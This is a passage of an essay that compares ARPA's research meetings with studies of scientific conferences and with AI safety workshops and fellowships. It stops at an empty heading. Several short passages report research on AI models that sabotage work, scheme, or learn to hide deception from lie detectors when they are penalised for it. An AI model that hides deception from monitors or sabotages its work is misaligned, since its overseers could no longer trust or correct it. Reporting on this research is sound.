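Suppose, for example, that 100 people attend a workshop and 60 of them later work in its field. If 50 of 100 comparable applicants who did not attend also end up in the field, the workshop's estimated effect is 10 percentage points, or about 10 of the 60 careers. That estimate is uncertain, because with groups this small the 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. And if the organisers admitted the 100 best applicants and turned away the rest, some or all of the 10-point difference may be due to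 their selection of applicants rather than the workshop.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, tried to remove this effect from data on the Gordon Research Conferences, week-long gatherings of 80 to 150 scientists on a single topic. They matched each of 1,254 people who attended 15 biology conferences between 1992 and 1995 with one or two researchers who had similar topics and publication records, and counted joint papers for five years before and after. They had hoped to compare accepted applicants who attended with those who didn't, but the organiser's privacy concerns prevented it.

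People looking for collaborators may be more likely to attend a conference, and publication records do not identify them. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman predicted each person's attendance from distance to the venue, years of experience and similarity to the average attendee, and used the prediction in place of actual attendance. They estimated that a conference raised collaboration with fellow attendees by 9.4 percent among people who had never worked with any of them, and by 19.5 percent among people who had. Without the correction, the first estimate was an increase of 10.5 times.

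The two figures are on different scales, so comparing them directly exaggerates the effect of selection. For the corrected estimate, Chai and Freeman added one to every count before taking logarithms, because many counts were zero. For somebody starting from zero, 9.4 percent therefore means about a tenth of a joint paper. The 10.5 must be a ratio of the counts themselves, since these attendees averaged only about 0.2 joint papers with each other after the conference. On the scale of the corrected figure, the raw gap was probably no more than 20 percent, so the correction may have removed about half of it.

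The correction is open to doubt because it assumes that distance, experience and similarity affect joint papers only through attendance. But among attendees, Chai and Freeman found that junior researchers were 64 percent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other attendees, and that people from farther away formed fewer. When they analysed everyone together, they estimated that collaboration between attendees fell by 1.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. Their study is better evidence of how hard it is to remove selection than of how much a conference achieves.

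### Chance meetings and a cancelled one

Random assignment avoids the problem because ambition and talent then don't affect who meets whom. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) built it into a competition for $800,000 in grants for medical imaging at Harvard. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three identical evenings in early 2012. The experimenters divided the 402 participants at random among rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters about their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of the posters and contact details from all three nights.

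Of the pairs who had been in different rooms on the same night, 0.16 percent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 percent of pairs who had been in the same room. That is an increase of 75 percent, but very small in absolute terms. Of some 6,700 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues would have expected about 11 to do so without the shared room. A room of 32 people contains 496 pairs, so the 90 minutes produced about 0.6 extra joint applications per room.

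The estimate is also very imprecise, though the effect was probably positive. The increase was 0.12 percentage points with a standard error of 0.07, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. The 95 percent interval in the article is 4 to 112 percent for the relative increase, but the rounded figures imply one closer to −10 to 160 percent.

Both groups in the experiment attended the event, so it measured only the effect of sharing a room. The effect of holding a meeting at all is harder to isolate, because organisers rarely cancel one after people have signed up. The American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans in August 2012, less than 48 hours before it was due to start, as Hurricane Isaac approached. The programme was already public, and *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used it to identify the people who were due to attend.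 The study compared collaboration among these people with collaboration among participants in the previous three years' meetings, then subtracted the change over the same period at a similar meeting in the Midwest, which went ahead each April. This method assumes that collaboration at the two meetings would otherwise have changed in parallel.

The outcome was whether a participant later wrote a paper with someone else on the programme, not counting co-authors of the paper they were presenting. Across all the meetings, 15.6 percent of participants did. The cancellation reduced this share by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.1.

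This is a firmer result than Harvard's, but it rests on one cancelled meeting, and anything else unusual about that year's participants would look like an effect of the storm. Campos and colleagues checked the most likely alternative explanations. Some academics had called for a boycott because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages, but they found no sign that the boycotters had gone to the Midwest meeting instead. The association's job interviews were also cancelled, but about as many candidates found academic posts as in the years before and after. The estimate is probably too low because the programme listed co-authors who had never planned to travel.

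Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the 2012 participants should have produced 624 joint papers and published only 548. The article by Campos and colleagues counts collaborating pairs, not papers, but the difference is also 76. This is 12 percent of the collaborations they expected, yet less than one in 100,000 of the 8.8 million possible pairs, because even after a normal meeting only about six pairs in 100,000 went on to collaborate. The most useful figure for somebody deciding whether to pay for the travel may be one lost collaboration for every 55 people on the programme.

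### More research or different partners

Two people who meet at a conference and write a paper together may each have given up a paper with somebody else. Campos and colleagues found no detectable change in how many papers people published after the cancellation (an estimated fall of 0.01 papers per person, with a standard error of 0.02). Papers with other people on the programme fell slightly and papers with outsiders rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. At the Gordon conferences, the total number of collaborations rose by 2.1 percent, which was also not statistically significant. Both results suggest that scientists mostly exchanged one partner for another, but neither study could have detected a small increase in total output.

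The new partners may still have been better ones. Pairs from the cancelled meeting who published together did so in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than the journals of pairs whose meeting took place. Campos and colleagues concluded that the meeting had matched people better, not just given co-authors time to improve their work face to face. Their evidence was that the cancellation did no more harm to papers already on the programme if two authors had been due to attend than if one had. This conclusion is reasonable, but the journal comparison covers only pairs who published, and the cancellation changed which pairs did. At Harvard, reviewers gave applications from pairs who had been in the same room about the same scores as the others.

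The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit funder, holds the Scialog meetings for early-career scientists. About 50 of them spend three days in discussion with some 10 senior scientists. On the last day they form teams of two to four and write proposals, and the funder pays for five to eight of these. Participants who want the money have to find a partner at the meeting, so a partnership prompted by the seating plan is likely to displace another one. The seating plan may therefore strongly influence who joins whom while hardly changing how many teams form.

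### Small groups and strangers

In *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues used the records of four Scialog meetings with 254 participants. Between 3.5 and 6.3 percent of the possible pairs at these meetings wrote a proposal together. The researchers estimated each pair's contact by assuming that everyone in a session speaks for the same length of time, so that a session of T minutes with N people gives each pair 2T/N minutes. A pair gets 7.5 minutes of contact from either 15 minutes in a group of four or 45 minutes in a group of twelve. Pairs who collaborated had 63 percent more contact than pairs who did not.

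The organisers used a computer program to assign people to sessions in a way that mixed disciplines and separated acquaintances. They then chose among many schedules that scored about equally well, so the assignment was not random. Zajdela and colleagues reconstructed 2,500 alternative schedules that the organisers might have picked for one meeting. The pairs who eventually collaborated had more contact under the real schedule than under 99 percent of the alternatives, which would be very unlikely if contact made no difference. However, if the organisers preferred schedules that put promising pairs together, that preference could explain some of the result.

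Among complete strangers at that meeting, 15 percent of pairs who shared a small session wrote a proposal together (95 percent interval, 10 to 21), compared with 1.7 percent of pairs who did not share one but could have under another schedule (0.85 to 2.8). That is an increase of 13 percentage points, or nearly ninefold. At Harvard the increase was 0.12 percentage points. The rules of the two competitions probably explain much of the gap, since a Harvard applicant could choose a partner who had not attended, and two-thirds of the applications there included only one participant.

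Zajdela and colleagues also fitted a model that treats scientists as molecules in a solution. In its simplest form, the probability P that a pair will collaborate changes over time as

dP/dt = S·i·(1 − P) − W·P·(1 − i),

where i is the intensity of their contact as a fraction of the maximum, and S and W are the rates at which contact strengthens the connection and separation weakens it. When contact stops, i is zero and P falls back towards zero, as if the two had forgotten each other. The preferred version therefore adds a threshold. If a conversation is intense enough for long enough, the pair settles at a higher probability and stays there after they part. This version fitted all four meetings better than the seven alternatives that the researchers tried.

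The model's advantage was smallest at a 2015 meeting on astrophysics, where the participants already knew each other best. A model that used only prior acquaintance did nearly as well there, and the researchers think their own model suits people with little previous contact. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, a 2026 study, extends the work on Scialog from pairs to whole groups. Daniel Abrams, one of Zajdela's co-authors, told the Research Corporation for Science Advancement (2025) that his team was also studying how facilitators influence who speaks and who ends up collaborating.

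Meetings seem to be best at introducing people who already have a subject in common. Among the pairs who applied together at Harvard, 11 of the 19 from the same room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 from different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues tested several subgroups, so one could have stood out by chance. But the cancellation in New Orleans also reduced collaborations most within the same broad theme, although this result was weaker among people who were certain to have attended. A plausible reason, given in *Engineering serendipity*, is that people find it more rewarding and less uncertain to deal with others who resemble them.

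Researchers have not settled whether such introductions work as well online. The Scialog paper used data only from in-person meetings and left the comparison with virtual ones to future research, so it does not support the claim in Northwestern University's press release, *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022), that it "doesn't matter" whether a conference is in person or virtual. Boudreau and colleagues suspected that scientists need to meet in person more to find a partner than to work with one, but they did not test video calls either.

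### Whether findings spread

A scientist who cites a paper after hearing the talk might have read it anyway. iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences* describes a study that addressed this problem by using clashes in a conference timetable. Participants had marked the papers they liked in an online scheduling tool, and some of those talks took place at the same time. People later cited papers about 50 percent more often when they had been free to attend the talk than when they had a clash. The researchers also concluded that a sizeable share of what people learned came from talks they had not planned to learn from. The study appears to be the one Teplitskiy and Park (2023) described on a London School of Economics blog.

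The design compares talks at a conference that the same people attended, so a scientist's general enthusiasm cannot explain the difference. But a 50 percent difference in a small number of citations may be less than one citation, and a citation shows only that the citing author knew of the paper, which may not have changed their work.

Two other studies had similar results. According to Campos and colleagues, Leon and McQuillin found in an earlier article that papers on the cancelled meeting's programme became less likely to be cited within two years. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studies scientists who sit together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, using the timing of their service to estimate the effect of meeting. Pairs who served together cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew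 with the number of times they met. The author took this as a sign that familiarity with another scientist matters, not just knowing that they exist.

Citations don't record what people learn before anyone publishes it. A French biologist told Chai and Freeman about hearing of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, long before there were any papers to cite. Memories like this have the same weakness as those of ARPA's meetings, because people remember the tip that turned out to be important and forget the rest.

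### Applying the results to ARPA

These studies make it look more credible that, as participants claimed, people found new collaborators at ARPA's meetings and findings spread there. The Harvard experiment is especially relevant to the notebook of project summaries that IPTO's investigators received, because all the participants at Harvard had the booklet of posters and sharing a room still seems to have had a benefit beyond it.

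These studies do not test the claim that the meetings gave people a shared identity, because none of the researchers measured whether participants felt part of a community. They also do not show whether meetings can found a field. The political scientists and biologists in them already had departments, journals and careers when they met, while Licklider's contractors had very few of these. To find out, researchers would have to compare young fields with and without such meetings, and there are few young fields.

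Even for new collaborations, these figures can't be applied to IPTO's meetings. Fifteen investigators form 105 pairs. With Harvard's increase of 0.12 percentage points, an annual meeting would produce one extra collaboration every eight years, while with Scialog's increase of 13 points, it would produce about 14 in a single year if every pair shared a small session. The two results differ by a factor of about 100 because of how each funder set up its grants and whom it let people work with. IPTO's arrangements were different from both. Its investigators already had contracts and their own laboratories, so they did not need a partner from the meeting to get paid. If the director wanted two of them to cooperate, he could use their funding to make it happen.

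The investigators also met every winter, and many had known each other for years. Results from the astrophysics meeting suggest that introductions are less useful in such a group. The study of review panels suggests that repeated meetings lead people to draw more on each other's work, which is consistent with Chai and Freeman's larger figure for people with earlier joint papers. After the first few years, a yearly PI meeting was therefore probably a poor place to find a new collaborator, but it may have become more useful for learning what old acquaintances were doing.

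Averages also give every collaboration the same weight. Clark's idea for the small computers came out of one session in Ann Arbor, and he and Taylor did not write a paper or proposal together as a result. A study that counted joint papers would have recorded that session as a failure. A funder who hopes for one such idea in ten years cannot learn how likely it is from these experiments, because even a few thousand participants are too few to measure something so rare.

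The evidence fits the graduate student conferences better. The students were young, came from different laboratories and worked on related subjects, and most had probably not met before. In these ways they resembled the participants at Scialog and the junior scientists who gained most at the Gordon conferences. Cerf said the students got to know each other there and learned what other groups were doing, which is close to what the studies measured.

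## AI safety meetings for established researchers and grant holders

IPTO's director invited his investigators to meetings, funded them, and decided afterwards whether to continue their funding. In AI safety, governments, foundations and AI companies all fund research, and the organisation that calls a meeting is often not the one that funds the people who attend. A meeting with a programme similar to IPTO's can therefore have quite different effects.

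### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. It invited AI researchers from universities and industry, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. About 80 people came, according to the institute's *2015 a year in review*. Their task was to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. No journalists attended, and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives "candid and constructive discussions" as the reason for these rules.

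In San Juan, Nick Bostrom spoke about research on making superintelligence safe, and Mike Osborne presented work on how automation would affect jobs, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. Shortly afterwards the organisers published an open letter and a document on research priorities, which reflected many of the views expressed at the meeting.

Soon afterwards, Elon Musk, one of the participants, announced a gift of $10 million to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute called for proposals on 22 January, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. According to Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, the institute first planned to give out $6 million of Musk's money. By August the Future of Life Institute (2015) had selected 37 teams for about $7 million,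 or roughly $190,000 each, with Open Philanthropy contributing alongside Musk.

IPTO awarded contracts before it held its meetings. The researchers in San Juan met before the grants programme existed, so they had no contract with their host to protect. They could apply for grants three weeks later.

The institute claimed that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety before the conference. According to Timelines Wiki, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the subject for years, later called the conference a turning point. Both organisations had reason to see it that way. The grants are firmer evidence of its importance because they have dates and amounts, although Musk might have given the money without the conference.

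The institute held a second private conference in 2017 at Asilomar, California. Musk and Bostrom came again, and so did Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. This time the institute released a set of principles for the responsible development of AI. Unlike the network discussed by the investigators in Ann Arbor, which ARPA was about to pay for, the principles came with no funding, so people could agree to them without changing their work.

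### The Alignment Workshops

The main recurring meeting is the Alignment Workshop. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first workshop, according to *alignment workshop talks*. FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, has hosted the later ones. Its *Past Events* lists eight workshops up to July 2026.

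| Date | Place | Attendance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | 80 |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | 149 |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | 129 |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz | 160 |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | over 150 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | over 300 |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | over 200 |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | nearly 200 |

The attendance figures come from the organisers' own accounts, such as Tan's *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024), *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) and *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The workshops have taken place about every six months on average, roughly twice as often as the PI meetings of the 1970s. FAR.AI scheduled five of them close to a large machine learning conference. Many participants were travelling to the city anyway, so these workshops saved even more trips than a PI meeting did.

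FAR.AI generally does not fund the people it invites, and it has to raise money for the workshops. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, FAR.AI described its workshops and then asked readers for donations. It also does research, and three of its staff spoke in Seoul. FAR.AI is therefore more like an investigator who hosts the others than like IPTO's director.

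This limits what FAR.AI can do with an agenda. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), its chief executive, Adam Gleave, opened the London workshop by arguing that AI companies and governments have no shared standard for what makes a system safe. In Seoul he asked for a technical standard that would assure safety with more than 99 percent confidence, and hoped that regulation, market incentives and voluntary commitments would lead everyone to adopt it (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). Gleave can only persuade people to adopt such a standard, whereas Taylor controlled his contractors' funding and could simply announce the ARPANET.

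### What people bring and who comes back

Every IPTO project wrote up its year for the PI meeting, whether or not the year had gone well. Most people at an Alignment Workshop don't present anything, and those who do can choose the work they most want others to see. FAR.AI named 34 speakers in its account of the London workshop, which had more than 200 participants.

Talks are also short. The Singapore workshop fitted more than 40 presentations into one day, including twenty five-minute lightning talks. A speaker can announce a result in five minutes, but the audience has no time to challenge the speaker as Taylor's researchers did at PARC. The first workshop, which was also the smallest, may have been closer to that style, since the organisers said its recordings captured many questions, interjections and debates.

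At the larger workshops, more of the argument probably happens between sessions. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes the London meeting as experienced by a researcher who had recently moved into AI safety from physics and industry. The researcher was testing whether methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge remove it or only stop the model from expressing it. FAR.AI gave participants an app for arranging private conversations. The researcher had three or four scheduled conversations a day and many more over coffee and meals.

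Two people independently told the author to see the same researcher, whose work overlapped with the project. He had thought about the problem for longer and criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Another researcher suggested a possible collaboration during a coffee break. A PI meeting could produce matches like these. But the London evidence is one enthusiastic account. Its author had just got through a selective application and wrote it before knowing whether the collaboration would happen.

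A core group returns regularly, but most of the programme changes each time. Stephen Casper, who works on the security of AI models and on policy, was a speaker or panellist at all six workshops from Vienna to Seoul. At least eight of the 34 London speakers had spoken or sat on a panel at an earlier workshop. IPTO's investigators, by contrast, kept coming for as long as they held contracts.

Work in progress can also come up again at later meetings, so people who attend several can follow a question as it develops. In San Diego, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI spoke about training AI models with lie detectors, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Three months later, in London, Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind presented the Obfuscation Atlas, which showed that such training can backfire. In Seoul, seven months after the San Diego meeting, Cundy explained that a heavier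 penalty for detected deception mostly taught the model to hide it, but that at some settings training with the detector led the model to work honestly where it would otherwise have cheated.

The workshops' results are harder to identify. The clearest is a joint position paper that scientists published after a smaller FAR.AI meeting in Berkeley in April 2024, where they discussed ways to give quantitative guarantees that an AI system is safe. But FAR.AI says they had "independently converged" on these ideas beforehand, so the meeting helped them write down an agreement that already partly existed.

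FAR.AI publishes testimonials from three people for the main series. Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who had served on the programme committee for Vienna, called the Alignment Workshop the most productive academic event for its length that he had attended. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who had served on the programme committee for Santa Cruz, called it her "go-to event". The third is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had given keynotes at three of the workshops. Their opinions are useful, but all three had helped shape the event.

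The study of the cancelled political science meeting found about one lost collaboration for every 55 people on the programme. At that rate, a workshop the size of the London one would produce about four collaborations. FAR.AI could get a much better figure by asking all the attendees a year later whom they had worked with since the workshop and whether they had first met there.

### Funders who gather their grant holders

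The Alignment Project at first appears to be the closest counterpart to IPTO's programme. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the £15 million fund for alignment research on 30 July 2025. Nine days later Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist, announced an invitation-only conference in central London for 29–31 October, with some travel support. His announcement, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, was addressed to users of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs.

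The conference fell between the fund's application deadline and its decisions, so it was not planned as a meeting of grant holders. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, full applications were due on 15 October, and applicants would hear the outcome between 5 and 19 November. Irving wanted the fund and the conference to bring in experts from complexity theory, software verification and other fields, including people who had never worked on AI safety. Its purpose was closer to that of the 2015 conference in San Juan than to that of a PI meeting.

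The UK AI Security Institute and its partners received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. They shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then more funders had joined and total funding had risen to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

Each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "Research Sponsor", an expert from the institute. Licklider also helped researchers write their proposals, but he then approved them himself. Under the guidance, a panel independent of the sponsors makes the final assessment. This protects applicants who get on badly with their sponsor, but it also sets aside some of what the sponsor has learned about them.

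After the award, the institute follows each project separately. Researchers report on milestones, receive their money monthly in arrears, and may have check-in meetings with their sponsor. IPTO learned about its projects partly by watching investigators question each other. A sponsor can ask equally hard questions in private, and a researcher may answer more honestly, but researchers on the other 59 projects don't hear the answer. A meeting of all 60 projects would be too large for long talks, so it would have to rely on small sessions.

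The grants are also short. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Many researchers would have finished before a second yearly meeting, and some before the first. When the institute announced the grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. IPTO's investigators could build trust over several winters because the office kept funding them.

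The Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* is a closer match in structure, on a smaller scale. Foresight, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, invites about 80 people, including its own grantees and fellows, other researchers, and funders. A few participants give brief talks, and then everyone forms working groups to start projects, which can qualify for further funding. As at a PI meeting, the funder can watch the people it supports talk to each other and act on what it sees. But the workshop is more like the Scialog meetings in that participants have a reason to find partners, whereas IPTO's investigators came mainly to report on work they were already doing.

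### More than one source of money

Sixteen organisations support the Alignment Project, including government bodies such as ARIA (Britain's agency for ambitious research), charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and several AI companies. Each may score applications by its own criteria. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Open Philanthropy as the largest of several philanthropic funders in the field.

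AI safety has many funders, so none of them has the leverage that Taylor and Roberts used to bring reluctant laboratories onto the ARPANET. A researcher who dislikes one funder's plan can ask another for money. So a meeting is a weaker way to get everyone to adopt a common tool or standard, unless the funders have agreed on it first.

The same freedom helps groups that a funder rejects. When IPTO stopped funding Michigan, the university also lost its place in the community. An AI safety group that one foundation rejects may still get support from another foundation or a government, and its members can keep attending workshops that neither funder controls.

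Having several funders might also make people more willing to admit failures, since one disappointed funder would not end a project, but this depends on who hears the admission. A panel of leading alignment funders took part in the San Diego programme, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), so a researcher who described a failed project from the stage could have disappointed all of them at once. In the 1960s, Licklider's group of officials who funded computing compared notes in his office, without an audience of people seeking funding.

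Some funders also have a stake in the results. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. ARPA wanted computing research useful to the military, but it did not sell the computers its contractors criticised. A grant holder who finds a serious fault in an AI company's model may have to announce it at a meeting with that company, which helped pay for the work. The independent panel reduces this problem when applications are assessed, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may still be reluctant to criticise a funder.

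### Rival companies and unreleased models

The AI companies share some findings that an academic could not easily have learned from outside. At a workshop in San Diego, Sam Bowman described Anthropic's six-month assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. The assessment drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. He also said that work with a model in real use had exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. At the same workshop, Maja Trębacz said that an OpenAI model now reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that more than 80 percent of the developers' reactions were positive. She warned that people might rely on it too much.

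Gleave gave the San Diego audience a reason for companies to be open about safety: "We're only as safe as the least safe model." If one company's system causes a disaster, every company may suffer. Explaining a safety method also gives away less than explaining how to make a model more capable, though the two can be hard to separate.

Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle when the subject is a future model. Heart and Sher could show ARPA's other contractors a system they had not yet built. A company's researcher can do the same with an unreleased model only if the company agrees to let competitors know about it.

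Two talks in Seoul illustrate the difference. Noam Brown of OpenAI explained that the company's GPT-5.5 had scored 82 percent on a cybersecurity test, against 79 percent for its predecessor. The gap was misleadingly small because the older model had spent longer thinking about its answers. This was a useful lesson for anyone who tests models, but GPT-5.5 had already been released. In the other talk, Alan Chan of GovAI, which studies AI governance, said that nobody in the field knew how far companies had gone in using AI to do their own AI research. Some company employees presumably did know, and a PI meeting would have been a natural place to ask them.

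Off-the-record rules help only partly. At the London workshop, everything was off the record by default, including messages on the event's platforms. According to *London Alignment Workshop*, journalists could attend but could report a conversation only if the other person clearly agreed, and plenary speakers could choose to go on the record. A rule like this lets a company researcher admit doubts without being quoted in the press. But he is still bound by any promise of confidentiality to his employer, and competitors can still use any secrets they hear.

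But secrecy also makes meetings more valuable compared with the alternatives. Kay and other students from ARPA's laboratories could drop in on each other's projects and look at unfinished machines. Companies that compete for customers are unlikely to allow rivals such visits, so their researchers may have few other places to talk face to face. Their conversations would therefore be harder to replace, even though they probably share less in each one than ARPA's investigators did.

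### Disagreement about the aim

ARPA's researchers could use each other's tools because they all wanted interactive computing. People at the Alignment Workshops all want advanced AI to be safe, but some doubt that the systems others are trying to fix can be made safe at all.

In Seoul, Gleave wanted engineers to build safe systems from parts they could test separately. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, argued that patching or steering current models could not work, because the danger came from building them to pursue goals. If he is right, much of the work on controlling goal-directed systems is at best a stopgap. His group is developing "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Serban conceded that the design depends on the unproven assumption that intelligence can exist without goals.

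Researchers at the London workshop disagreed about the evidence that models scheme, that is, pursue their own aims while hiding them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted to work out which training conditions lead a model to scheme. Christopher Summerfield of Oxford doubted that researchers had properly demonstrated scheming, and argued that research on it might be misleading. He thought some of its methods were circular, and compared it to experiments in the 1970s that tried to teach language to apes.

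Taylor would probably have wanted each speaker to state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. A programme of short talks does not require this, and two speakers can disagree completely without answering each other. At the same workshop, Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute argued that researchers could settle many current disputes about how to oversee AI systems, and he called for experiments aimed at the exact points on which people differ. Researchers would have to agree on what those points are before they could design the experiments.

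Size makes this harder. The San Diego workshop had more than 300 participants, and Newell had doubted that even ARPA's 250 or so contractors of the 1980s formed a community. FAR.AI offers breakout discussions and one-to-one conversations, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, which are better suited to a long argument. Broad disagreement may still help a funder, who hears objections that a group with a single approach would not raise. But it also makes one laboratory's tools and results less likely to be useful to another.

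### The case against invitation-only meetings

Private meetings can narrow the range of views even when nobody intends it. Organisers tend to invite people whose work they know and respect, as IPTO's directors did, and those people meet funders, recommend others and join later committees. FAR.AI invited only about 15 percent of the applicants from one AI safety fellowship to the London workshop, according to *My First AI Safety Workshop*, and the fellows had already been through a very selective process.

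A narrow group may also choose a narrow set of problems. In London, Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute said that AI safety research had blind spots about democratic values, social and political harms, and what happens when many AI systems interact. She thought academics were well placed to study these subjects independently. FAR.AI does invite critics of the field to speak, including Jin and Summerfield, though its organisers still decide which ones.

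Organisers say they keep meetings private mainly so that people will speak freely, which was the Future of Life Institute's reason in 2015. They also say they want variety. When Richard Ngo opened the New Orleans workshop, he said its goal was to connect diverse approaches to the risks of AI. FAR.AI draws its programme committees from companies, universities and non-profits, and publishes recordings of many talks. It has also held larger, less formal events alongside some workshops. Tan (2024) reports in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* that about 250 researchers came to an open social evening in Vienna and nearly 100 to an informal day of talks and discussions.

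Releasing recordings is a good response to the charge of secrecy but a weaker one to the charge of exclusion. Someone who watches a talk online can learn the result but can't question the speaker or meet other attendees, and the newcomer in London found the conversations much more valuable than the talks. A better defence of selection, from the same writer, is that everybody had passed a high bar, so people trusted each other enough to take a stranger seriously.

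The Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford, scheduled for 14 May 2026, was free and welcomed people without research experience, according to AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events*. Organisers of closed workshops could use such events to find people outside their own circle and reserve workshop places for them.

FAR.AI could also check whether its selection favours particular views. Applicants describe their experience, their interest in alignment and the questions they want to discuss. By comparing the application forms of equally qualified people it accepted and rejected, FAR.AI could see whether some approaches were missing because their supporters had never applied or because it had turned them away.

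## AI safety workshops and fellowships for newcomers

The students IPTO brought to Illinois in 1968 were already doing research that the office paid for, so it did not have to persuade them to take up computing. The organisers of most AI safety programmes for newcomers instead invite people who are curious about the field, or who know it but work elsewhere, and hope that some will change careers. Doctoral fellowships are closer to the ARPA model, because the fellows have already chosen research and share a funder.

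### Doctoral students with the same funder

Open Philanthropy chose its first seven AI fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants and set aside about $1.1 million for them over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). It chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants for the second class, according to its own *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). By 2022, the program had supported about 40 fellows in five classes, at an average cost of a little over $200,000 per fellow.

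Open Philanthropy wanted its AI fellows to become a community as well as to finish their degrees. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) announced plans for gatherings once or twice a year, where fellows could get to know one another, hear about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. Cerf described the benefits of ARPA's student conferences in almost the same terms. The gatherings might have been especially useful because the fellows' subjects varied so widely. The class of 2021 included one student who worked on making AI systems trustworthy, another who studied the incentives that automated decisions create, and a third whose methods had applications in structural biology.

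It is much less certain that the gatherings took place. Open Philanthropy announced the plan in 2020 and repeated it in the same words in 2021. The 2021 announcement came three years after the first class, but it still described the gatherings as future events and mentioned no past ones. In 2022 Open Philanthropy repeated its hope for a community but left out the sentence about gatherings. The fellows may well have met, since Open Philanthropy had no duty to publish an account of a private event. An event programme or one fellow's recollection would settle the matter.

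The Future of Life Institute has supported doctoral students since 2021. It pays their fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows, of whom eight joined in 2022 and two in 2025. Six were at Berkeley and could easily meet each other without a conference.

The institute promises its fellows invitations to virtual and in-person events with other researchers. A forum announcement, *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, said that fellows were expected to attend annual workshops. But a commenter pointed out that the announcement seemed to confuse the doctoral fellowship with the postdoctoral one, so the workshops may have been for the postdocs. According to *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley,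 there was also an information session for shortlisted applicants about places in academia where they could work.

Some fellows did work together. Stephen Casper at MIT, Cynthia Chen in Zurich and Usman Anwar at Cambridge, all from the class of 2022, helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI models with human feedback. An ARPA director would have been pleased with that, but the three may not have met through the fellowship. Researchers with the same interests have many other places to meet, such as the Alignment Workshops, where Casper later became a regular speaker.

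The fellowships also differ from ARPA's funding because they support individuals rather than laboratories, which affects what a meeting can do. Because IPTO funded laboratories, a student came to Illinois with knowledge of a particular machine and its programs, which students from other laboratories might want to use. A fellow's work depends mainly on his university and supervisor, so two fellows may have little in common apart from their funder and a concern about AI. The institute is not accepting applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

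### Four days in Bodega Bay

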